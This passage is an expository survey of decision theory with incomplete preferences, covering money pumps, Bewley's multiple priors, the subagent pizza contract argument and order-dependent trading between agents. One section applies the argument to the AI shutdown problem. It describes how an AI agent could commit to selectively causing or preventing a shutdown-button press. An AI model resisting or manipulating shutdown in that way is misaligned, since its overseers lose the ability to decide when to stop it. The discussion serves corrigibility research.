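| Sweetening | Swap once and keep B, or swap twice | Keep B, or take A-plus |

In the souring sequence, A beats A-minus, so the agent can't plan to swap twice. If it swaps once, the second condition stops it from swapping again, because A was available earlier. In the sweetening sequence, A-plus beats A, so the agent must make the first swap. It may then stop at B, which A-plus doesn't beat.

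Petersen proves that when the agent knows what each plan leads to, a plan allowed at the start remains allowed as the agent carries it out, and anything allowed later was already part of a plan allowed at the start. The agent can therefore reach all the strongly maximal results and no others. He proves this for an agent that picks its favourite plan afresh at each step and for one that predicts its own later choices. For an agent that picks a plan and sticks to it, the result is immediate.

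He also extends the proofs to cases where chance affects which offers arrive, but there he assumes that the agent has precise probabilities and that only its values are imprecise. The two sequences here don't need this extension, because the agent knows which offers will follow and is unsure only about what the bets will pay.

Gustafsson would object to the second condition because an agent holding B refuses A-minus only because it once could have had A, which he regards as a sunk cost. Thornley answers that the agent never has to act against a preference, since its earlier options only settle a choice between two bets it can't rank. An agent with cyclic preferences, however, must at some point choose an option it likes less if it is to escape a money pump by sticking to a plan.

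There may also be more reason to attend to sunk costs than Gustafsson allows. *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) develops a rational analysis of choice under incomplete preferences and applies it to the sunk cost effect and status quo maintenance.

### Offers the agent isn't sure of

Wentworth replies that an agent following the Caprice Rule must know in advance which trades it will be able to make. Real agents can plan ahead and still not know this. He suspects that such rules rely on a weakness of small decision trees, which implicitly exclude any chance of other trades.

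Thornley answers by including the chance of each trade in the agent's plans. Suppose an agent that accepts B has a known chance q, independent of the state, of then being able to swap it for A-plus. The agent considers a plan to take B and then swap if it can. If p = 0.4, the plan is worth 2.6q + 4.4(1 − q), which is always more than A's 1.6. If p = 0.6, it is worth 1.6 + 3.8q, which is more than A's 4.4 only if q is above about 0.74. The agent must therefore accept B if q is 0.75, but if q is 0.5, it can't rank the plan against A and may keep A.

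One might object that the agent should accept B even at one in two. Whatever happens, it will have either A-plus, which is better than A, or B, which is not worse. But Thornley shows that this principle leads to cyclic preferences. Let B-plus be (−3, 11). If the agent had to prefer any option that might turn out better and can't turn out worse, it would have to prefer

- B to a coin toss between B-minus and A-plus,
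- that coin toss to A,
- A to a coin toss between A-minus and B-plus, and
- that second coin toss to B.

Petersen replies to Wentworth that his own proofs hold for trees of any size. The rule therefore doesn't depend on small trees, but the proofs don't show that it is practical. An agent that might meet thousands of dealers would have to compare a vast number of plans, while the status-quo rule needs one comparison per offer.

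Without foresight, the agent wouldn't do better by deciding in advance how to choose between A and B, either. Thornley imagines two equally likely situations. In the first, only an agent that takes B can go on to A-plus. In the second, only an agent that takes A can go on to B-plus. An agent that always takes A misses A-plus in the first situation, and one that always takes B misses B-plus in the second, so each has a one-half chance of missing out. Choosing at random gives the same chance. If the first situation had a probability of 0.6, always taking B would lower the chance of missing out to 0.4, but only foresight could eliminate it.

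Petersen extends his rule to offers the agent never imagined, so that the agent never picks something worse than an option it knew it could have had. Suppose the agent swaps A for B, expecting no further offers, and the dealer then offers A-minus for B. The agent must refuse because it could have kept A, whereas an agent that had held B from the start could have accepted. Past options can therefore settle choices that the agent's preferences leave open.

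Petersen proves a limit on this effect, but his proof assumes that if x is comparable to y and y to z, then x is comparable to z. Bewley's agent violates this assumption because it can compare O = (0, 0) with both A and B but can't compare A with B.

### Memory, foresight and the order of offers

We can see which rules remove order dependence by returning to the agent that holds O and is offered A and B by two strangers, in either order. The last column of the table assumes the agent knows about both offers from the start, except under the one-offer-at-a-time rule, which ignores future offers.

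| Rule | Souring sequence ends with | Sweetening sequence ends with | The agent must remember | The agent must foresee | Does order decide between A and B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo, one offer at a time | A | A | Its holding | Nothing | Yes |
| Gustafsson's precaution | A | B or A-plus | Nothing | Later offers | No |
| Thornley's and Petersen's rules | A or B | B or A-plus | Better options it passed up | Later offers | No |
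| Inertia applied to whole plans | A | A-plus | Its plan | Later offers | No |

Under the last three rules, the agent may plan for either bet, whatever the order.

Even if the agent doesn't foresee the offers, Thornley's and Petersen's rules allow the same final holdings in every order, provided that each offer is open whatever the agent did before. The agent may take an undominated bet when it arrives, because no earlier offer beats it, and no later offer forces the agent to give it up. But the order can still change how likely the agent is to end with each bet. Suppose the agent tosses a coin whenever it can't rank an offer against its holding and both are allowed. It ends with A half the time if the offers come in the order A, B, A-minus, and three quarters of the time if they come in the order A-minus, B, A. In the second order, it holds A-minus half the time when A arrives, and trades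 up. Otherwise it holds B and tosses the coin again.

The last row of the table applies Bewley's treatment of surprises to a dealer who announces both swaps at once. The agent's current plan is to keep A. In the souring sequence, no other plan is better under every prior. In the sweetening sequence, only swapping twice is better under every prior, so the agent adopts that plan as its new status quo. It therefore goes on from B to A-plus even though it can't rank the two.

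This version of inertia gives the agent the extra 1 in each state without letting it stop at B. But it requires the agent to stick to its plan while holding B, which conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability if stopping at B is wrong because of the plan. It also depends on what the dealer announces. If he mentions only the first swap, the agent compares B with A, refuses, and never hears about A-plus.

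## Two people who must agree on a pizza

Bewley's agent trades only when every prior favours the trade, like a committee that acts only when every member agrees. John Wentworth generalised this comparison in a 2019 essay, *Why Subagents?*. He argued that a committee whose members all have vetoes can represent any incomplete preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences aren't circular. He saw nothing inherently wrong with such preferences then, but later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that the committee's members would do better to sign away some of their vetoes, and that a single agent with incomplete preferences would do better to complete them.

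### How many members a committee needs

If an agent has transitive preferences and can't rank two options, x and y, we can arrange all its options in a list that respects every preference it has and puts x above y. Adding this ranking would create a circle only if the agent already preferred y to x. We can likewise make another list that puts y above x. We make both lists for every pair the agent can't rank, and give each list to a committee member.

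If the agent prefers one option to another, all the lists agree, so the committee approves the trade. If the agent can't rank the two, at least one member vetoes a trade in either direction. The committee therefore accepts exactly the trades the agent would accept.

This method often produces more members than necessary. Mathematicians call the smallest number needed the order dimension of the preferences. Complete preferences need one member. An agent that prefers pizzas with more toppings, but can't rank mushroom against pepperoni, needs two.

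With three toppings, the same agent needs three. It can't rank mushroom alone against pepperoni with anchovy, so some member must put mushroom alone higher. Likewise, some member must put pepperoni alone above mushroom with anchovy. These can't be the same member, who would then have to rank

mushroom > pepperoni with anchovy > pepperoni > mushroom with anchovy > mushroom,

which is a circle. The same goes for any two of the three toppings, so each needs its own member.

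Two members are enough to represent Bewley's agent in the running example, one with prior 0.4 and one with prior 0.6, because only the extreme priors matter. They have the same tastes and disagree only about the state, whereas the members in Wentworth and Lorell's example disagree about what they like.

### Anchovy first or pepperoni first

David and John have to share a pizza. They start with plain cheese, and people offer them other pizzas in exchange for the one they have. They trade only if both prefer the new pizza.

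| Utility of each pizza | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| For John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Suppose the first offer is anchovy and the second is pepperoni. John and David both prefer anchovy to cheese, so they accept. David then vetoes pepperoni, and they end with anchovy. If the offers are reversed, they accept pepperoni and John vetoes anchovy, so they end with pepperoni.

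Pepperoni and anchovy are like the bets A and B, since whichever comes first keeps the other out. Mushroom is like (9, −5), the bet that pays 1 less than A in each state. Both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't agree on how either compares with anchovy.

### Signing away a veto

Suppose David and John will get two offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy, which makes nine equally likely sequences. With vetoes, they end with mushroom in two, pepperoni in four and anchovy in three. David's expected utility is (2 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 3 × 3)/9 = 19/9, and John's is also 19/9.

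Before any offers arrive, they sign a contract. John will no longer veto a trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David will no longer veto one from anchovy to pepperoni. This changes the result of only two sequences:

- If mushroom comes first and anchovy second, they now end with anchovy instead of mushroom. David gains 2 and John loses 1.
- If anchovy comes first and pepperoni second, they now end with pepperoni instead of anchovy. David loses 1 and John gains 2.

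| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Each person's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With vetoes | 2/9 | 4/9 | 3/9 | 19/9 |
| With the contract | 1/9 | 5/9 | 3/9 | 20/9 |

The contract leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and moves a probability of 1/9 from mushroom to pepperoni. Anyone who prefers pepperoni to mushroom would welcome this, however they feel about anchovy. So the contract would still help both men if their utilities changed but their rankings of the pizzas did not.

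The contract also removes the order dependence. The pair now ranks sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, and always ends with the highest-ranked pizza it has been offered.

### When the pair has to draw lots

The contract balances because the two sequences it affects are equally likely. With four offers instead of two, the contract no longer balances. The pair then has more chances to trade anchovy for pepperoni, and David would be worse off if both men gave up their vetoes.

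Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomise. With four offers, John could give up his veto for certain while David gives up his with 52% probability.

| Four offers | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 8/81 | 46/81 | 27/81 | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| Only John gives his up | 1/81 | 40/81 | 40/81 | 2.48 | 2.00 |
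| Both give theirs up | 1/81 | 65/81 | 15/81 | 2.17 | 2.62 |
| David draws lots | 1/81 | 53/81 | 27/81 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

The 52% keeps the chance of anchovy where it was, so again the only change is from mushroom to pepperoni. But with these utilities, any chance between 38% and 80% would leave both David and John better off than their vetoes do. David would prefer a chance close to 38% and John one close to 80%, so they still have something to bargain over.

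The lottery also leaves some order dependence. David keeps his veto 48% of the time, and the pair then still ends up with anchovy or pepperoni depending on which comes first.

### The general claim

Wentworth and Lorell extend this to any agent with finitely many possible holdings that trades only for something it prefers. They call its preferences strongly incomplete if it prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either, as with pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy.

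Such an agent can add two preferences, each with some probability. The first is for the third option over the worse of the other two, and the second is for the better one over the third. Raising the first probability makes the agent end with the third option more often, and raising the second makes it do so less often. Some combination of these probabilities therefore leaves the frequency of the third option unchanged, while the agent ends with the better option more often and the worse one less often.

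They conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because an agent that can commit itself has a reason to keep filling these gaps until none are left. A utility function can describe the preferences that remain. They put options that the agent can't rank on the same level, show that the levels form a complete ranking, and number the levels.

On this account, David and John have a utility function even when David keeps his veto and the order of offers still decides between anchovy and pepperoni, because the two pizzas get the same number. That is a generous use of "utility function", since neither man is indifferent between the pizzas. The exception stops applying to Bewley's agent once small bonuses are among the possible offers. Adding a small bonus to A doesn't enable the agent to rank it against B, so its preferences are then strongly incomplete.

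Wentworth and Lorell present all this as a sketch for others to make rigorous, and they list several weak points themselves.

### Members who look ahead

One weak point is that David and John treat each offer as if it were the last, yet sign a contract because of offers still to come. Wentworth and Lorell reply that this can happen when someone or something else sets the preferences in advance. A designer, or evolution, might give an agent preferences that take later offers into account, even if the agent itself doesn't look ahead.

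Alternatively, the members could look ahead while trading too, judging a pizza partly by what they might get for it later. If many vegetarians were offering sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, a mushroom pizza would be worth having even to someone who didn't like it, though less so as time ran out. Wentworth and Lorell expect most of their argument to still hold in this case, although the members might have to commit to a policy that responds to news, rather than to a fixed ranking.

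It doesn't always survive with two offers. Suppose the first offer is mushroom. If they accept, John will veto anchovy, so David can expect 4/3. If they keep the cheese, they will accept whatever comes next, which is worth 2 to David on average. So David vetoes mushroom. John vetoes anchovy as a first offer because it would leave him with 1 instead of an expected 2. If the first offer is pepperoni, John wants it and David expects 2 either way, so suppose David accepts.

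The pair then ends with mushroom in two of the nine sequences, pepperoni in five and anchovy in two. David's expected utility is 18/9 and John's is 21/9. John would refuse the earlier contract, which gives him only 20/9.

No other contract could help both of them either. If we add David's utility to twice John's, pepperoni scores 8, and mushroom and anchovy score 5 each. Any contract that helped both men would have to raise the expected total, which is already as high as it can be because the pair always ends with pepperoni when it is offered and never ends with cheese.

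(If David refused pepperoni when it came first, each man would expect 2, and the contract would help both.)

The loss here came from ignoring the second offer, which fits Thornley's objection that the step-by-step rule is at fault. But Wentworth and Lorell can also claim some support, because the far-sighted pair acts as if it were maximising a single utility, the weighted total, in which mushroom and anchovy are tied. Order still decides between those two, but now the pizza offered last wins.

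### Members who expect different offers

The contract also assumes that David and John agree about which offers are likely. Suppose again that there are two offers and the members don't look ahead, but David thinks pepperoni is three times as likely as mushroom on each offer, while John thinks the reverse. David expects to give up anchovy for pepperoni three times as often as he gets anchovy in place of mushroom, so he expects to lose 3 for every 2 he gains. By his own estimates, John also expects to lose 3 for every 2 he gains.

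Drawing lots doesn't help here, because David would insist that John's concession be at least 1.5 times as likely to take effect as David's, and John would insist on the reverse. In general, they can agree on odds only if David's estimate of the ratio of pepperoni to mushroom offers is less than four times John's.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people with different beliefs could add bets or insurance to the contract. John could agree to pay David if pepperoni is offered, in return for David paying him if mushroom is. Each would then be paid in the case he thinks likely, which is also the case where he expects to give way. But this requires money or something else they can divide besides the shared pizza.

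### Holding each other to the contract

Even if both were glad to sign a contract, one of them may later want to withdraw from it. Suppose that two offers are coming and the first is mushroom. With one offer left, David's concession can no longer matter but John's can, so John would now like his veto back. If the first offer is anchovy instead, David would like his veto back. So in two cases out of three, one of them wants to withdraw after the first offer.

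With four offers and a lottery, one of them regrets the contract even sooner, after the draw but before the first pizza arrives. If David has to give up his veto, his expected utility falls to 2.17, and if he keeps it, John's falls to 2.00. Both figures are below the 2.23 they would have had without a contract.

The contract argument came from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who persuaded Wentworth of it. Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* gives a case where the members would want to keep such an agreement. Alice and Bob know they will get one of two equally likely offers. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other gives Bob $1,000,000 and costs Alice $1. Even if they can't pay each other afterwards, they can agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes. Soares thinks sufficiently capable agents will do this because they want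 the money.

If they can compensate each other, they don't have to rely on luck. In another of his examples, one trade takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms, and a second gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Alice would veto the first trade on its own, and Bob would veto the second. But if they accept both and Alice then gives Bob a pepper, each ends up with one more pepper than they started with.

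Soares concedes that the two people can't decide how to divide such gains from their utilities alone, because the scale of each person's utility is arbitrary. They also need a shared idea of fairness. Wentworth replies in the dialogue that the pancreas and the thalamus won't start making side deals over energy, however persuasive the theory. Soares accepts that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps. The contract argument therefore applies better to agents that can negotiate and bind themselves than to systems with vetoes in general.

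### Can priors bargain?

An agent's priors can't make contracts, and an agent can choose as a committee would without containing one. Petersen objects on these grounds in the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, writing that building a group out of several agents isn't the same as building one agent with incomplete preferences. Wentworth answers that if the committee's members would trade with each other, the single agent should commit itself to act the same way, though he admits he has never worked through the mathematics.

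The pizza case translates to Bewley's agent as follows. Suppose the agent holds (0, 0) and expects two offers, each equally likely to be (9, −5), A = (10, −4) or B = (−4, 10), regardless of the true state. If it judges each offer as it comes, it ends with (9, −5) in two of the nine possible sequences, A in four and B in three. If it instead commits to swapping (9, −5) for B and B for A, it ends with (9, −5) in one sequence, A in five and B in three. Since A yields 1 more than (9, −5) in each state, the commitment raises expected utility by 1/9 under every prior.

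The agent only had to compare two plans, without any bargaining, and by Bewley's rule it should adopt a plan that is better under every prior. It then behaves exactly like an agent with a single prior between 0.5 and about 0.536, since only such an agent ranks A above B and B above (9, −5).

A single agent has an advantage over David and John because no other member can break the agreement. It still has to swap B for A, which it would refuse if it considered that swap alone. But as with the planned insurance, it will make the swap if the plan is its status quo.

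In another way, priors are worse placed than people. Alice can give Bob a pepper, but nothing can be transferred between priors, because the agent has only one holding. A bet on state 1 would look good at p = 0.6 and bad at p = 0.4, so it could serve as a kind of transfer, but an outsider would have to offer it.

An agent with many priors about the state may well have many about the offers too, which is a harder problem. Suppose it thinks A could be anywhere from half as likely as (9, −5) to twice as likely, and that any of these ratios could go with any of its priors about the state. Then no lottery over the two commitments is an improvement under every prior. The commitments can help only if the highest ratio the agent considers possible is less than about 2.1 times the lowest. Otherwise, it keeps judging offers one at a time, and their order still matters. When the offers are complete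 surprises, the agent has no probabilities for them and can't make this calculation.

There is pressure to complete one's preferences, but it depends on knowing quite a lot about what is coming. The pizza example assumes that David and John know the exact odds.

### Why the argument came up

Wentworth and Lorell wrote their essay after Thornley had proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) describes the aim as an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing, even when this means giving up something they value.

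Wentworth explains in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* why this calls for incomplete preferences. While the button is unpressed, the agent should be willing to spend resources to turn a poor result into a good one. But it should spend nothing to move between either of these and a result in which someone has pressed the button. It can't be indifferent between the pressed result and each of the other two, because it would then be indifferent between the poor result and the good one.

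These three results are related in the same way as mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy, so the contract argument applies. The agent could commit to causing a button press in some cases that would have turned out poorly, and to preventing a press in others, where it then gets the good result. With the same odds as in the two-offer example, the button would still be pressed three times in nine, but the agent would have caused one of those presses and prevented one other press. That defeats the purpose of the button, which is to let people choose when to use it.

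Thornley replies in the discussion there that filling gaps can't reverse preferences the agent already has. He would train the agent to refuse any action that lowers its expected utility given shutdown at some time without raising it given shutdown at any other. Resisting shutdown takes time and energy, so he expects the agent to refuse to do it. This argument seems stronger against plain resistance than against selective resistance. In the example, selective resistance raises the chance of a good result, given that the button stays unpressed, from 4/6 to 5/6, which might be worth some time and energy.

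*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) develops the proposal further. The agent has preferences only between equally long courses of events. Thornley proves that this, together with other conditions, makes the agent maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

Wentworth and Lorell later used vetoes again in their own design, *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*. The AI has two members. One acts as though the button will certainly be pressed and has the goal the AI should have in that case, while the other does the same for the case where it isn't pressed. The AI takes a default action unless both agree to another. One reader commenting on the proposal objects that either member could demand a larger share by threatening to veto everything. David and John could make the same threat, and if neither backed down, they would end up with the cheese pizza.

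## Two traders exchanging claims

Unlike David and John, who have to share whatever pizza they end up with, two people who trade with each other can end up with different things. Both must still agree to every exchange, and the order of the proposals can again determine the result.

A claim on a state pays 1 if that state occurs and nothing otherwise. Ruth and Sam each start with 10 claims on state 1 and 10 on state 2, written (10, 10). Ruth gives state 1 a probability of 0.4 and Sam gives it 0.6. Both care only about their expected payoff. Neither can sell claims they don't have, because otherwise they would trade without limit.

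Claims on state 1 are worth more to Sam than to Ruth, so she sells him some in exchange for claims on state 2. If she gets r claims on state 2 for each claim on state 1 she sells, she gives up 0.4 and gains 0.6r, so she needs r above 0.667. Sam gains 0.6 and gives up 0.4r, so he needs r below 1.5.

Suppose a broker proposes two rates, 0.7 and 1.4, one after the other, and Ruth and Sam trade as much as they can at each.

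- If 0.7 comes first, Ruth sells all 10 of her claims on state 1 for 7 claims on state 2. When the broker proposes 1.4, she has nothing left to sell.
- If 1.4 comes first, Sam spends all 10 of his claims on state 2 and gets about 7.14 claims on state 1. When the broker proposes 0.7, he has nothing left to pay with.

| Rate proposed first | Ruth's final holding | Sam's final holding | Expected payoff for Ruth | Expected payoff for Sam |
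|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | (0, 17) | (20, 3) | 10.2 | 13.2 |
| 1.4 | (2.86, 20) | (17.14, 0) | 13.1 | 10.3 |

Both started with an expected payoff of 10, so both gain either way. They can't agree to reverse any of the trade afterwards, because Ruth would give up at most 0.667 claims on state 2 to get back a claim on state 1, and Sam would want at least 1.5 for it.

Ruth and Sam each have a single prior, but as a pair they follow the unanimity rule, so nobody can take them through a cycle of trades that ends in a sure loss. The pair can't rank the two outcomes because Ruth prefers one and Sam prefers the other.

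The order matters only because the trader dealing with Ruth runs out of claims. If the broker limits each proposal to 4 of Ruth's claims, both trades go through in full in either order, and she holds (2, 18.4). With a limit of 5, she ends with (0.71, 20) if the trade at a rate of 1.4 comes first and (0.36, 20) if the trade at 0.7 does.

Like David and John, Ruth and Sam could do better with a contract. If the two orders are equally likely and there is no limit, Ruth can expect 11.67 and Sam 11.74. Agreeing in advance to trade only at a rate of 1 would give each of them 12.

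### Trading before the price has settled

In Léon Walras's account of how markets reach equilibrium, an auctioneer calls out prices and nobody trades until supply equals demand. At a rate of 0.7, Sam wants 14.3 claims on state 1 but Ruth has only 10, so the auctioneer raises the rate. At 1.4, Ruth offers 10 and Sam wants only 7.14, so the auctioneer lowers it. The market clears at 1, and Ruth ends with (0, 20) and Sam with (20, 0), whichever rate the auctioneer tries first.

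Francis Edgeworth modeled trade as step-by-step barter that continues until no exchange could make both parties better off. Uzawa (1989), in *On the stability of Edgeworth's barter process*, credits him with showing that the result depends on the path of bartering as well as on people's starting holdings. In Walras's process, the result depends only on the starting holdings.

*Stochastic Non-Tâtonnement Processes and the Attraction Principle* (Dognini, 2025) reviews the later work on Edgeworth's idea. Economists usually assume that the total amount of each good is fixed, that everyone trades at the same current price, and that trade makes people better off. Stephen Smale added assumptions about how prices adjust and a condition related to transaction costs, and proved that such processes exist and lead to a Pareto optimal allocation, in which no one can be made better off without making someone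 else worse off.

There are usually many such allocations. Ruth might end with no claims on state 1 and between 16.67 and 20 on state 2, or with all 20 on state 2 and up to 3.33 on state 1. Where she ends depends on the rates, the amounts traded and the order of the trades. Economists have struggled to find a convincing rule for the path that trade takes, so Dognini treats the path as random and simulates many of them to find how likely each final allocation is.

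The traders could also follow a fixed rule for dividing their gains. In *Decentralized pure exchange processes on networks* (Cassese and Pin, 2024), each pair splits the gain in utility equally, which requires comparing one person's utility with another's. Under this rule, Ruth and Sam would always trade at a rate of 1, and the order of the broker's proposals would no longer matter.

With more than two traders, the outcome can still depend on who meets whom first. Suppose Tess has the same beliefs and starting claims as Sam. If Ruth meets Sam first, she sells him all her claims on state 1 at a rate of 1 and has none left for Tess. Sam's expected payoff rises by 2 and Tess gains nothing. If Ruth meets Tess first, the gain of 2 goes to Tess instead. The economist Foley considers such unequal treatment of people with the same preferences and endowments a general feature of trade out of equilibrium.

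### Wealth inside a market

Markets also first led Wentworth to incomplete preferences. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he recalls wondering what utility function the world's financial markets had, and concluding that they had none. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he explains that nobody can extract money from an ideal market, but the theorems that would give it a utility function implicitly assume that its path doesn't matter. Trade changes how wealth is distributed among the people in the market, which affects what trades they will accept next.

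The order of the rates also affects how Ruth and Sam end up. Valued at a rate of 1, each starts with holdings equivalent to 20 claims on state 2. If the rate of 0.7 comes first, Ruth ends with the equivalent of 17 and Sam with 23. If 1.4 comes first, Ruth ends with 22.86 and Sam with 17.14. Together they hold 20 claims on each state in both cases.

Now suppose a stranger offers them 2.5 claims on state 1 for 3 claims on state 2. If 0.7 came first, Sam accepts, because the trade raises his expected payoff by 0.3. If 1.4 came first, he has no claims on state 2, and Ruth wouldn't give up hers at that price. She would want at least 4.5 claims on state 1 for her 3 on state 2, so Sam would have to add 2 of his own and get nothing back. An outsider who knew only their beliefs and their combined holdings couldn't predict whether they would accept.

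*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* has a similar example, in which Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms. At the same market price, they accept a large offer if Alice owns nearly everything and refuse it if Bob does. Soares acknowledges that this example depends on unequal starting wealth. Ruth and Sam start with equal wealth, so the later difference comes entirely from the order of the proposals.

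Soares replies to Wentworth that a market can have preferences about who gets what, and that its wealth looks like a hidden influence only to someone who looks just at total holdings. Knowing who holds what would let the outsider predict Ruth and Sam's answer to the stranger. But it wouldn't give the pair a preference between their two possible outcomes, so the order of the broker's proposals would still determine which one they reach.

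### When each trader has several priors

Suppose Ruth and Sam become less sure of their probabilities, and each adopts a set of priors that extends 0.1 on either side of their old probability. Ruth's set now runs from 0.3 to 0.5 and Sam's from 0.5 to 0.7. Ruth will sell a claim on state 1 only if the trade is good even when p = 0.5, so she needs a rate above 1. By the same reasoning, Sam will buy one only at a rate below 1. They can't agree on a rate, so each keeps (10, 10).

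Bewley uses this condition to explain why people seldom bet. Two people will bet on a state only if one's highest probability for it is below the other's lowest. With more than two states, they will bet only if their closed, convex sets of priors have no prior in common. Both versions assume that payoffs are in units of utility.

| Sets extend on either side by | Ruth's priors | Sam's priors | Rates that both accept |
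|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.667 to 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.818 to 1.222 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.7 | None |

In the middle row, Ruth refuses 0.7 and Sam refuses 1.4, so the broker's proposals lead to no trade in either order. Rates closer to 1 could still produce different results in different orders, but Ruth would now end with at least 18.18 claims on state 2, compared with 16.67 before. Having several priors reduces the effect of the order, because that effect comes from Ruth and Sam's disagreement with each other.

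In the last row, Ruth and Sam would still trade at a rate of exactly 1 under the more permissive rule, which accepts ties under some priors. If their sets were any wider, they wouldn't trade under that rule either.

Ruth and Sam start with full insurance, since each will receive 10 whatever happens. *Subjective Beliefs and ex ante Trade* (Rigotti, Shannon and Strzalecki, 2008) proves that, when the total to be shared is the same in every state, full insurance is efficient (Pareto optimal) if and only if the traders have some belief in common. With single priors of 0.4 and 0.6, Ruth and Sam share no belief, and both would rather gamble. Once their sets both include 0.5, staying at (10, 10) is efficient, so the broker's failure to interest them in a trade is not a missed opportunity.

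### Insurance between identical traders

Bewley notes that having several priors could also discourage people from insuring each other, even if they have the same preferences and very unequal endowments. He assumes here that each extra unit is worth less to a person who already has more.

For example, Maya holds (11, 9) and Leo holds (9, 11). Each has utility log(x), and their priors put the probability p of state 1 between 0.4 and 0.6. If they shared the single prior 0.5, Maya would swap one claim on state 1 for one of Leo's claims on state 2, and each would have 10 for certain. But at p = 0.6, Maya values a claim on state 1 at 1.5 × 9/11 ≈ 1.23 claims on state 2, so she won't sell it for less. At p = 0.4, Leo values it at only about 0.81, so he won't give more. They don't trade, and this outcome is Pareto optimal too.

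Maya and Leo will trade if their endowments are unequal enough. Suppose Maya starts with (14, 6) and Leo with (6, 14), and the broker proposes two new divisions. The first would give Maya (12, 8) and Leo (8, 12). The second would give each of them (10, 10).

| Maya's holding | Expected utility if p = 0.4 | Expected utility if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| (14, 6) | 2.131 | 2.300 |
| (12, 8) | 2.242 | 2.323 |
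| (10, 10) | 2.303 | 2.303 |

Leo's figures are the same with the columns swapped. Both proposals are better than the starting point for both people under every prior, so they accept whichever comes first. They then refuse the other, because Maya prefers (12, 8) if p = 0.6 and (10, 10) if p = 0.4. With the single prior 0.5, they would end with full insurance in either order. So having several priors can create order dependence between traders as well as reduce it.

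The size of the steps matters for the same reason. If Maya and Leo swap claims one for one in very small steps, and each step becomes their new status quo, they stop at (12, 8) and (8, 12). A single swap of 4 claims would instead take them to full insurance.

### Many equilibria from a single round of trade

Rigotti and Shannon (2005), in *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets*, study a whole market of people with Bewley's preferences, assuming that everyone can buy and sell claims on every state at common prices. They find that uncertainty leaves both the equilibrium prices and the final holdings indeterminate, whatever people start with. But prices and holdings change continuously with the underlying conditions, so adding a little uncertainty to a standard market moves its equilibria only a little. They also give conditions under which uncertainty stops people from trading some assets.

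*Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium* points out that people in this model trade only once and that all the equilibria are Pareto efficient. Because there is no series of offers whose order could matter, the model has multiple equilibria but not order-dependent outcomes.

Maya and Leo's market has many equilibria even at a single price. Starting from (14, 6) and (6, 14), they could swap any number of claims from 2 to 4, one for one. Each would prefer the result to their endowment, and neither could trade at that price for anything they preferred to the result. An equilibrium model doesn't determine how many claims they swap, but the broker does by choosing what to propose first. The order of proposals has this effect only if each accepted trade becomes the new status quo.

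Dana and Riedel (2012), in *Intertemporal Equilibria with Knightian Uncertainty*, extend Rigotti and Shannon's analysis to many periods. They also compare each person's final plan with their original endowment, and not with any position reached along the way. An equilibrium has inertia if everyone who trades prefers the new plan to that endowment. (Their version of "prefers" allows ties under some priors.)

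Inertia can rule out trade. Dana and Riedel report Rigotti and Shannon's result that if not trading is an equilibrium, it is the only equilibrium with inertia. Any other would have to make everyone who traded better off, which is impossible because an equilibrium without trade is already efficient.

The main example has two people with the same priors. In each period, one receives R + U and the other receives −(R + U), so their incomes always add up to zero. R is a risk, the running total of random steps whose distribution both people know. U is the same kind of running total, but they know only that its average step is between −κ and κ, and this average may change from period to period. The steps in both R and U are normally distributed with variance 1, and both people have the same constant aversion to risk.

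In every equilibrium, these two people fully insure each other against R. Whether they also insure against U depends on κ:

- If κ is at most 1, there is an equilibrium with inertia in which they insure fully against both.
- If κ is above 1, full insurance no longer has inertia. There is instead an equilibrium with inertia in which they insure against R and don't trade U at all.

The threshold is 1 because full insurance is worth a sure 1 per period to each person. With their degree of risk aversion, each would give up 1/2 per period to remove the variation in R and another 1/2 to remove the variation in U, and full insurance removes both. But under the most favourable prior, the person who receives U expects to gain κ per period from it, and so would rather keep U than insure fully if κ is above 1. The other person, who receives −U, expects the same gain from it under the prior most favourable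 to them.

If Maya and Leo's priors for state 1 extended a little above 0.603 and below 0.397, they would no longer accept full insurance in a single swap from (14, 6) and (6, 14), but they would still accept partial insurance. If their priors ran from 0.3 to 0.7, they wouldn't trade at all.

People who judged each plan by its worst case would insure fully against both R and U, however large κ was. In a 2010 version of the paper, Dana and Riedel remark that inertia and pessimism are both plausible ways for an individual to react to uncertainty, but have completely different effects on a market.

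Inertia doesn't reduce the equilibria to one. When κ is below 1, infinitely many equilibria with inertia lie close to full insurance. When κ is 1 or more, infinitely many lie close to the equilibrium without trade in U. The model has one market at the start and no successive offers, so this is again multiplicity rather than order dependence.

### When people choose what they start with

All these results take people's endowments as given. *Incomplete Preferences and Equilibrium in Contingent Markets* (Chambers and Melkonyan, 2018) shows that people with identical incomplete preferences may gain from betting if they can choose what to produce. A farmer, for example, can put more or less effort into preparing for a drought.

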